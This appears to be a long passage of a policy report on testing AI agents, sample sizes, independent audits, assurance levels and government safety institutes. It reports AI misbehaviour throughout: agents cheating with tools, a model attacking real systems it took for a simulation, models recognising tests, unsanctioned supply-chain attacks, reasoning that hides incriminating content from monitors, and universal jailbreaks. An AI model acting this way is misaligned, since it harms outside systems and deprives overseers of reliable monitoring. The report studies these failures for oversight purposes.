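Agents sometimes cheat as well. CAISI found agents using their tools to cheat, and built software to search old transcripts for it. When Anthropic tried new automated transcript monitors on its incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. It is safer for graders to review the actions first, without the model's explanation.

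Finally, pass-or-fail grading hides near misses. On 30 of the long tasks, models averaged 0.22 out of 1 when graded this way and 0.65 with credit for partial progress. If the task is dangerous, a near miss is a warning that the next model may succeed.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the refund agent resists all of 300 independent attacks. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The retailer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to about 10,000 failures per million such attacks.

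With no failures in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering that limit tenfold takes ten times as many trials. The table shows the cost at $1.84 and at $48 per trial. The first figure is the average per attempt in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), which made 21,730 attempts across nine benchmarks for about $40,000. The second is the average for the long tasks in Li and colleagues' tests.

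| Trials, no failures | Failure rate below | Failures still possible in a million uses | Cost at $1.84 each | Cost at $48 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | $550 | $14,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $5,500 | $144,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $55,000 | $1.4 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | $5.5 million | $144 million |

Testing alone can't show that a very harmful failure is rare enough, because nobody will run 3 million long tasks. For an agent that issues refunds, software that allows refunds only to the original card is much easier to check than the model's judgement.

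To claim a failure rate below 1% with one failure, the retailer needs 473 trials, rather than the 300 needed with none. It should choose the number of trials before starting, because a team that keeps adding trials until the result looks good will sometimes pass a bad system by luck.

The trials must also be independent, and often they aren't. If the team runs 300 trials by sending 30 different emails ten times each, and the agent nearly always treats the same email the same way, the results give little more information than 30 trials would, and the upper limit is close to 10%. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in guidance for NIST, recommend statistical models that estimate how hard each test item is and how much each source contributes to the variation in results. A small team can get most of the benefit by writing more emails and repeating each one fewer times.

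An attacker needs only one success, and an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. An agent that passed the 300-trial test could therefore still be more likely than not to be fooled by a fraudster who tries 100 times. To keep the chance of any success in 100 tries below 5%, the failure rate must be about 0.05%, and showing that takes around 5,800 trials without a failure. Limiting the number of tries is easier. If the retailer blocks a sender after five suspicious emails, an attack that works 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of succeeding, though the fraudster could get more tries by opening another account.

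Real attackers' attempts aren't independent of each other. Someone who resends the same email does worse than the formula predicts, because some attacks never work on some tasks. In CAISI's exercise, 25 attempts raised the average success rate only from 57% to 80%, although the formula would give nearly 100%. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do much better. Repeating a fixed list of attacks can't account for this, however many trials are run, so some of the budget should go to people or programs that adapt their attacks.

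Small samples also miss rare events. The three incidents that Anthropic found first involved six of the 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 transcripts would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the six.

### Limits, repairs and retests

The retailer should write down its limit before it sees any results. It might allow no payments to new accounts in 3,000 attack trials and require correct handling of at least 95% of honest complaints. It should also say who can delay the launch and what happens if the result is unclear. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers faced unclear results in 2025, when tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards. A limit has no effect if the team regularly finds reasons to relax it after a failure.

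After a repair, the team should retest the agent with attacks withheld from whoever made the repair, because the agent may have learned to resist only the attacks used to make the repair. The team should also repeat the honest complaints, since a clumsy repair can block real refunds.

Testing continues after release because the model, the tools and the attacks all change. The retailer could run 300 trials each month for about $6,600 a year, run more whenever its supplier changes the model, and add any fraud attempts it finds in its live logs to the tests. Someone must have the authority to act on the results. At OpenAI, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts about a model must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A testing programme is failing if scores keep improving on old attacks but not on new ones, or if nobody answers the alerts.

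### What to buy or hire

The budget below uses a rate of $800 per staff day, as in the retailer's standards budget. The 25 days fit within the 40 that the retailer set aside there for technical changes and tests. The numbers of days are assumptions.

| Need | Retailer's first year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test designer | 9 days | $7,200 |
| Subject experts | 4 days from fraud and customer service | $3,200 |
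| Isolated environment | 6 days to copy and seal the systems | $4,800 |
| Private test material | 4 days to write emails and attacks | $3,200 |
| Logging | 2 days | $1,600 |
| Computing power | 3,000 trials at $1.84 | $5,500 |
| Total | | $25,500 |

Computing power is only about a fifth of this bill. It can dominate for a developer whose agents work for hours:

| Test | What the price covers | Cost |
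|---|---|---|
| GAIA, general assistant tasks | One agent, all tasks | $8–$2,829 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal, software repair | One agent, all tasks | Up to more than $2,200 |
| PaperBench, reproducing research | One agent, 20 papers | About $9,500 |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | One model, 77 tasks | $285–$30,581 |

The software repair figure comes from *EarlyEval* (2026). In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Li and colleagues test agents on AI research. The average cost of a task ranged from $3.90 with Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to $89.90 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Several of the researchers work for Tencent, but the prices come from public lists. The cost estimates leave out discounts for rereading the same text, so the real bills could be lower.

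A model answers a question in one step, but an agent may take hundreds of steps and reread its growing history at each one, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the amount of text it reads. In Li and colleagues' tests, the first hour accounted for 18% of the cost and the third for 51%. Agents that fail also tend to work until time runs out, so 83% to 99% of each model's costs were spent on tasks it never solved.

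Question sets are also easier to shrink than agent tests. Researchers have cut a set of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Question sets allow savings of 100 to 200 times with little change in how models rank, compared with 2 to 3.5 times for agent tests. Agents are also inconsistent, so each task needs several runs. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate could fall from 60% in a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. Running every task eight times would raise the cost of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* from $40,000 to about $320,000.

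### Models that recognise a test

In-house testing relies on a system behaving the same way in tests as it will in use. A model that recognises a test might behave well only until it is released. AISI tested whether three Claude models would undermine research and found no sabotage, but cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

In the Anthropic incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as a test. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked them and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model's statements about its situation are therefore weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

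Improvement is also hard to measure when models can recognise tests. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. They may be better behaved, better at recognising tests, or both.

One way to check whether a model is reacting to signs of a test is to run each test in two versions that differ only in how artificial they look. If the failure rate changes, the model is reacting to those signs. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4% requires about 1,100 trials of each version, or roughly $4,000 in total at $1.84 per trial. Strict instructions about what is off limits can also reveal to the model that it is being tested, unless the agent has the same instructions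 in normal use, which is usually a good idea.

Deployers can test inside the real service, which most developers cannot do. The retailer's staff could place small orders from ordinary customer accounts, send 20 hostile emails a month to the live inbox, and check the ledger the next morning. With a low cap on refunds, the retailer would risk very little, and the agent would have almost no way to tell the test emails from the rest. The exercise would also show whether anyone notices when an attack gets through.

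## Using independent auditors and government testing institutes

A company that tests its own AI system also chooses the tests, decides when to stop and picks which results to publish. Independent auditors and government institutes can check those choices. A fairly thorough audit of a frontier developer might cost $1 million, about what Anthropic spends on computing power in 25 minutes, so price does not explain why audits are rare. Auditors struggle to get access to developers' systems and records, few people have the skills, and much of the money comes from the companies they audit.

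### What outsiders add to in-house testing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that outside experts regularly verify frontier developers' safety and security claims, using non-public information. It recommends auditing the whole company, because an accurate check of one product can still mislead. For example, an audit of ChatGPT in June 2026 might have found it well protected, but it wouldn't have covered OpenAI's internal tests, and models running in those tests broke into Hugging Face's systems a month later.

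Findings also go out of date. A developer can relax a filter, add a tool or send some users to a cheaper model a week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a finding to lapse when the conditions behind it change. They suggest automated checks for settings that change daily, and full reviews once or twice a year for things that change more slowly, such as how managers decide on a release.

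Outside testing also brings in different attackers. In CAISI's hijacking exercise, the most successful attacks came from government red-teamers rather than the model's developer. An auditor who visits several developers learns which practices are normal, and may notice that one company, unlike the others, leaves its internal tests unmonitored.

Outside testers can cause incidents as well as find them, as happened with tests by Irregular and AISI in 2026. They should follow the same isolation and monitoring rules as in-house staff.

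For its refund agent, the retailer could hire a security tester for five days. This would cost $10,000 at $2,000 a day, the rate assumed earlier for a certifier. The tester should get the agent's instructions, a copy of the sandbox and the earlier test results. Otherwise, the tester will spend half the week working out what the retailer already knows. The tester can't find out how the supplier trained the model or guards its weights, so the retailer has to rely on the supplier's auditor for that.

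### What an auditor needs to see

Most outside evaluators of frontier models get black-box access, so they can send a model questions and read the answers, as a customer can. Grey-box access adds part of what happens in between, such as the model's written reasoning. White-box access lets an auditor examine the model's weights and internal activity. Some of the most useful evidence is outside the model, in training records, source code, incident reports and interviews with staff.

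Auditors are often as short of time as they are of access. Brundage and colleagues report that testing windows before a release rarely exceed a few weeks and sometimes shrink to days. They also describe mundane obstacles, such as software errors that appear only after hours of testing, and companies that switch to a weaker version of the model at busy times without telling anyone. Limits on the number of requests can use up much of a short window. If an auditor runs 3,000 trials of an agent that makes 100 requests per trial, and the developer allows 50 requests a minute, the trials take 100 hours.

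Developers have some good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. An auditor who has seen an unreleased model could leak its secrets, perhaps to a rival that uses the same auditor. Companies already handle this problem in mergers, where a small team reads the other side's confidential papers in a closed environment and takes no part in decisions that could exploit that information. AI auditors could work the same way, on the developer's premises or on laptops the developer monitors.

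The auditor's tests also need protection, because a developer that can see them can train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and AISI have tried software that uses protected areas of Nvidia chips to hide the model from the tester and the tests from the developer, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each including the access granted at the levels below it.

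| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; the model's reasoning; some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; full safety documents; past incidents; staff from several departments | $1 million or more |
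| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' weights and training data; internal messages about safety; any system or decision the auditor asks about | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; the chips themselves; buildings and staff at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring software watches all its agents, which OpenAI's software failed to do in July 2026. An AAL-1 auditor would test the monitor on the one system under audit and rely on the company's statements for the rest.

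An AAL-2 auditor could ask for the logs of internal runs and interview the people who started them. If 5% of the runs had no monitor, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the company supplies the list the auditor samples from, so the sample can't include any run missing from it.

At AAL-3, the auditor would compare the list with the company's records of chip use, the kind of accounting that Dean and Larsen propose. A large unexplained block of computing would suggest a hidden run. The company could still falsify the records, so an AAL-4 audit would allow for that possibility. Several independently chosen teams would check the hardware, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to staff who report undisclosed computing.

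Audits at the two lower levels can therefore find carelessness, but they will probably miss a lie. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for any developer within about a year of the frontier, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

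A single AAL-1 audit is cheap, but it covers only one system and expires quickly. A developer that releases eight models a year and has each one audited would pay $2.4 million to $4.8 million. It could probably get an AAL-2 audit of its wider practices for less.

Nobody has tested the scheme as a whole, and the costs are loose estimates. Some professions would not call AAL-1 an audit, because the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. Several of the people behind the proposal also work for organisations that could win business from it, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and UL Solutions, a product safety company. The levels are still useful, because without them a company's press release can describe either a three-week test or a two-year investigation as "an independent audit".

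### Who does the work

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. AISI employs more than 100 of them. METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks, has 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. Other specialists include SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and Transluce, which studies what happens inside models. In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR and RAND, formed the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards.

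METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models was among the earliest AAL-1 audits. METR saw an unredacted version of the report and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable, a modest service that only an outsider with access can perform.

The security industry is larger and older. Companies have long paid security firms to break into their ordinary computer systems, and some leading AI developers already have conventional security audits. Fewer firms, such as Irregular and Gray Swan, specialise in attacking AI models. A developer could pass a conventional audit of its passwords and backups without anyone testing how hard its model weights would be to steal.

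Accountancy and certification firms have the most staff but know the least about AI. They do know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, which is a large part of an AAL-2 audit. It might make sense to put an experienced audit firm in charge of records and interviews and hire METR or SecureBio for the technical tests. One lead auditor would have to sign the whole report, because otherwise each firm could blame mistakes on another firm's part of the audit.

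### When the audited company pays

AI evaluators get their money mostly from donations and from developers' payments. An auditor who depends on a client has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks for leniency. Auditors approved the accounts of Enron and Wirecard for years before both companies collapsed in fraud scandals. Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients.

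AI developers have leverage over their auditors beyond payment, because they also control access to the next model. An evaluator that writes a harsh report could lose both the next contract and the chance to study the most advanced systems. Refusing payment removes the financial pressure, but the evaluator still depends on the developer for access.

Simple safeguards include fixing the fee before anyone knows the results, barring lead auditors from owning shares in the client, and requiring staff to wait a year or two before moving between auditor and client. The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard already bars fees that depend on the findings and requires evaluators to disclose financial ties.

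A limit on income from any one client is harder to apply. Financial auditors often use a threshold of 10% or 15% of annual fees. A firm that audited only six frontier developers, each paying the same fee, would earn about 17% of its income from each, exceeding both thresholds. It would need at least seven such clients to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. There are few frontier developers of similar size, so a limit favours large audit firms with other customers, though those firms may also hope to sell consulting to the developers.

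Taking the choice of auditor away from the company would do more. A regulator or an industry body could collect a levy and assign the auditors. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue, at its April to June 2026 rate, would raise about $46 million a year, enough to pay for 46 audits at $1 million each, though a regulator might spend some of it on checking the auditors.

Insurers are another possible source of money. They lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they want accurate reports. But Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work mainly for the everyday risks of using AI. An insurer could price the risk that AI agents handling refunds will pay fraudsters, because there will be many small losses to learn from, but it has no record of losses from models escaping their developers' control.

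At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They don't recommend a particular funding source, because there is little evidence on which works best.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois is the first American state to require annual audits of frontier developers. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed a set amount of training compute (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

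The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explain each failure and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as an examination of model risks and mitigations, which makes them sound like safety tests. Levi and colleagues describe them more narrowly, as a check on whether the developer obeys the law and has the internal controls to do so. The law requires the developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but the developer writes it, and Stelling and colleagues found that such plans are often too vague for outsiders to check. A developer could therefore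 get a clean audit report by following a plan that commits it to very little.

The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Such standards exist for company accounts, but Brundage and colleagues say that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. Unless someone writes these criteria before 2028, each auditor will have to decide what the phrase means.

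Even detailed criteria would leave room for argument. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, it is a safety incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. An auditor looking at OpenAI's July incident would have to judge whether the models used deception, whether the test was designed to provoke it, and how much it increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have a strong incentive to argue that the incident didn't count.

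Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. This presumably refers to investments and not the audit fee, since the developer hires the auditor. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that skipped one audit might therefore pay no more in fines than the audit would have cost, though it would draw attention from the attorney general and the press.

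Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that regulators could use audit reports to find their weaknesses, and that opponents could use the reports as evidence in court. It advises developers to review how legal privilege applies. Some of this is normal caution, but a company that sends every awkward document through its lawyers will give its auditor fewer documents to examine.

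### The White House accord and other demand

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed a one-page accord on AI safety. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company will set up internal controls, assign a team to check them, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have a board committee oversee the results.

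The accord is voluntary. It names no auditors, sets no technical standards for their work and provides no penalties, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

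CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement that each company that signed the accord will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. This order is odd, since an auditor hired in December may have no finished standards to audit against until the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that no deadline applies to the audits themselves. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for an AAL-1 test of one model.

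It's also unclear which evaluators the administration would trust. Eastland reports that officials had been wary of the best-qualified ones because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". If companies avoid specialist evaluators for political reasons, they will have to use firms with less experience of testing models.

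The EU's demand for independent evaluations comes from its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they meet part of the AI Act. Companies that sign the code agree to these evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, so a shortage of evaluators could excuse them. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. Vietnam goes further by requiring independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after major changes, according to Cooley.

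Before the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to use independent evaluators. Anthropic plans to let outsiders monitor measures such as its safety compute. This could come closer to AAL-3 than a yearly visit would, if the evaluators can see the underlying records and publish their findings without the company's approval.

### Whether there are enough auditors

Suppose ten developers each need a yearly AAL-2 audit costing $1 million, and employing an auditor costs $400,000 a year including overheads. Each audit would then pay for two and a half person-years of work, such as five people for six months. Ten audits a year would take 25 full-time auditors, which a field of a few hundred people could manage.

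AAL-3 audits are much harder to staff. At $4 million a year for each developer, the same ten companies would need 100 people. More than 100 of the existing specialists work for AISI, which developers cannot hire, and many others study a single risk, such as biological weapons. The audits would take most of the rest away from research and testing. Developers could easily pay twice as much if competition for the same people drove up the price, but that would not produce twice as many experts.

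Accountants and academics could fill some of the gap. Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills and would welcome the income. AI agents can take over routine work, such as searching millions of log entries for runs without a monitor, but people will still have to decide which gaps in monitoring matter.

Fear of lawsuits could reduce the supply of auditing. If an auditor with 30 staff approves a model that later does $1 billion of damage, a successful claim for even 1% of that, or $10 million, would probably ruin it. Small auditors may therefore turn down the riskiest systems, which most need auditing. Legal protection for auditors who follow accepted practice would help, but if it is too broad, it could leave victims with nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues want any protection to depend on how well the auditor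 did the job.

### What AISI and CAISI cost

Government institutes can test models without charging the developer. Britain's AISI, the best-funded of those with known budgets, received about £66 million a year as of January 2026. This was part of a settlement, starting in 2025, that reportedly totalled £240 million. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million to test new systems and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

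The extra money was part of a package of more than £600 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the plans to growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused security incidents during tests. The security items add up to £415 million:

| Security item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a £100 million laboratory | £165 million |
| AISI | £120 million |
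| Centre to find weaknesses in critical systems | £70 million |
| AI-based cyber defence | £60 million |

Only AISI's share, 29% of the total, pays mainly for testing AI. Most of the rest funds the use of AI to defend against other threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in free use of their models. The laboratory is separate from AISI, but a government that relies on gifts from two developers may find it harder to publish unfavourable findings about them.

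America's CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That amount would cover about four hours of Anthropic's computing bill. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a figure of about $15 million because it counts half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

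Comparisons of the institutes' funding differ because of the loan. Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, but the ratio is nearly nine if only CAISI's appropriation is counted. The table assumes an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound and that AISI receives its extra £120 million over three years, which would raise its budget to £106 million a year.

| CAISI's annual funding | AISI's budget as a multiple, at £66 million | At £106 million |
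|---|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 appropriation) | 8.8 | 14 |
| $15 million (with the loan) | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| $20 million (under H.R. 9363) | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| $100 million (sponsor's estimate of need) | 0.9 | 1.4 |

H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the work will eventually need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying it was too early to know the exact need. According to Transformer, a more practical reason was a rule that bars such bills from exceeding the House appropriations committee's ceiling, which was $20 million. Even if the bill passes, Congress must appropriate the money separately for fiscal 2027 and each later year.

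Comparable budgets for the EU, Japan, Canada, Singapore, South Korea and China are hard to establish. All of them except China belong to the same international network as AISI and CAISI, and its members began a joint exercise in testing agents in 2025. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Most had institutions and plans for governing AI but were weaker at evaluating models and verifying companies' claims. The method would miss any secret government testing, but the results suggest that many countries have set up institutions before giving them the means to do this work.

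### What the institutes' money can't buy

AISI and CAISI both depend on developers for access to models. Neither can order a company to hand over a model, delay its release or fix a fault. Developers have reasons to cooperate, since they get expert testing for free and can mention it to customers, but they can also give an institute less time than it needs, such as three days for tests that take three weeks.

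CAISI has had little influence even within the US government. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model at issue days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the tests had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the White House was hostile to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

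AISI has more influence, though it has no regulatory powers either. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is only indirect evidence of which institute did better work, because the companies chose what to include and CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

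British funding can't guarantee access to American models. The US government has shown that it can restrict a model's export. If a future restriction covered testing, AISI could have no new models to test, however good its testers were. A formal agreement that exempts allied institutes from such controls might be worth more to Britain than another £100 million.

Pay limits hiring at both institutes, because the people they need can earn far more at a developer. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that CAISI needs the resources to bring talented people into government for short tours of duty. These tours would keep CAISI's knowledge current, but an examiner who expects to work for a developer next year has a reason not to offend one. A waiting period before joining a developer would reduce this conflict of interest, but it would also deter some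 of the best candidates.

### Public, private or mixed

The case for government testing is strongest where the work needs state secrets or serves nobody's commercial interest. A government can tell its testers what foreign intelligence services can do, and it can let a few cleared specialists check whether a model helps with nuclear weapons. It also doesn't risk losing a client's fee by reporting bad results. But a government has its own interests, as the treatment of CAISI shows. A ministry that wants AI companies to invest in its country, or that uses their models in its army, may not welcome a damaging report.

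Private auditors can pay more and hire faster than government institutes, and they can work in several countries. No single official could suppress all their findings. Competition between them should produce better methods, but it could also make audits more lenient, since companies tend to prefer an auditor who causes little trouble.

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that Congress created after Enron's collapse to inspect the auditors of listed companies. An equivalent for AI would license auditors, repeat a sample of their audits and withdraw licences for poor work. Repeating an audit is expensive, but it shows whether two competent teams with the same access reach the same conclusion. If they often disagree, customers shouldn't put much trust in either.

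According to Transformer, a draft American bill called the Great American AI Act would require each frontier developer to have an auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditors would be private organisations, and developers would not have to follow their recommendations. The bill had not been introduced by July 2026.

Dividing the work between private auditors and government institutes seems better than leaving it all to either one. Private auditors can check records and controls each year, while government institutes test for the most serious dangers and check the auditors. This works only if the institutes have enough experts of their own to recognise a bad audit, and CAISI, on $10 million a year, would struggle to do that as well as test models.

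Customers can apply some of the pressure that the law does not. Before renewing its contract, the retailer can ask its AI supplier for the latest audit summary and check the assurance level, the model version, the exclusions and who paid for the audit. If the summary covers last year's model, or leaves out agents that can move money, the retailer will learn little from it about the refund agent. The retailer can also ask which recommendations the supplier has carried out, and write a deadline for the rest into the contract.

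## Checking whether the spending reduced risk

A supplier can pass every audit and spend more on security each year without becoming any harder to attack. A funder needs to distinguish four kinds of evidence to judge whether an investment worked.

| Evidence | For the refund agent | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | $25,500 for the first year of testing | Share of computing power used for safety |
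| Activity | Trials run, certificates held | Audits completed, safety plans published |
| Performance under attack | Share of new attacks that succeed | Time an expert needs to get past the safeguards |
| Harm in use | Wrong refunds, leaked customer records | Crimes and accidents involving the model |

Only harm in use measures deployment risk directly. Performance is the best substitute where harm is rare or hard to trace.

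Most published figures cover only inputs and activity because companies already have that information in their payrolls and project plans. To measure performance, a company has to pay skilled people to expose its weaknesses, and a bad result helps attackers as well as customers. Harm is even harder to count, since a victim may never learn that AI played a part. Bengio and colleagues report that scams, blackmail and fake intimate images made with AI are well documented, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited.

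Different kinds of evidence can conflict. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal one works on many such requests. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, the search cost about $1 million. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing up to the July 2026 launch, according to a summary by Penligent, a security vendor. AISI's testers had much more access than an ordinary user, and they might have found even more jailbreaks without OpenAI's search.

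### Hours needed to break a safeguard

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, contains the best-known evidence of improvement. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of one leading model, using a weakness that was already public. Getting past the safeguards of another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. But both attacks worked, and AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

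The comparison covers two models and one kind of misuse, requests for help with biological weapons, which is among the kinds most heavily defended against. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as an improvement between model generations. AISI doesn't name the models or say that they came from the same company, so part of the difference could be that one developer was more careful than the other. AISI saw much less progress at some developers, for other kinds of misuse, and for models whose weights anyone can download.

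A 40-fold increase can also be small in absolute terms. If an expert costs $200 an hour, the price of a bypass rose from about $33 to $1,400. That might deter a casual amateur, especially as AISI expects a novice to need far longer, but it wouldn't deter a group that is already paying for a laboratory. A bypass also doesn't necessarily lead to harm, because the model's answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. The government acknowledged that the results came from controlled tests and were not an assessment of real-world risk.

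AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that developers put into them, which is its most useful finding for a funder. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, and in data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The finding supports spending more, but AISI published no spending figures alongside the results, so a funder can't use the results to work out what another $1 million would buy.

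### Newer results that disagree

Later AISI results don't show a clear trend. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in spring 2026, AISI's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to GPT-5.5. That can't be compared with the earlier seven hours because the two tests covered different kinds of misuse. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the test, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

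AISI has also tested whether models attack outsiders without being asked. In its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), models worked on a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated world. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other people will install. The oldest model tested, GPT-5.5, never completed such an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

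OpenAI's own test gave the opposite result for the same two newer models. It measured whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its assigned scope. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports failure rates of 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.0% for Astra.

Both results can be right. OpenAI built its test after the Hugging Face incident, and a model that has learned to avoid one kind of mistake can still make others. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed the simulation. AISI's figure counts only completed attacks, so it depends on the model's skill as well as its willingness. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

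Counts of misbehaviour can also fall because detection has got worse, so a lower count shows improvement only if detection is at least as good as before. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. If, hypothetically, monitors caught 80% of Sol's lapses and only 40% of Astra's, the two models would have had about the same number of lapses. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring.

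### The price of a jailbreak

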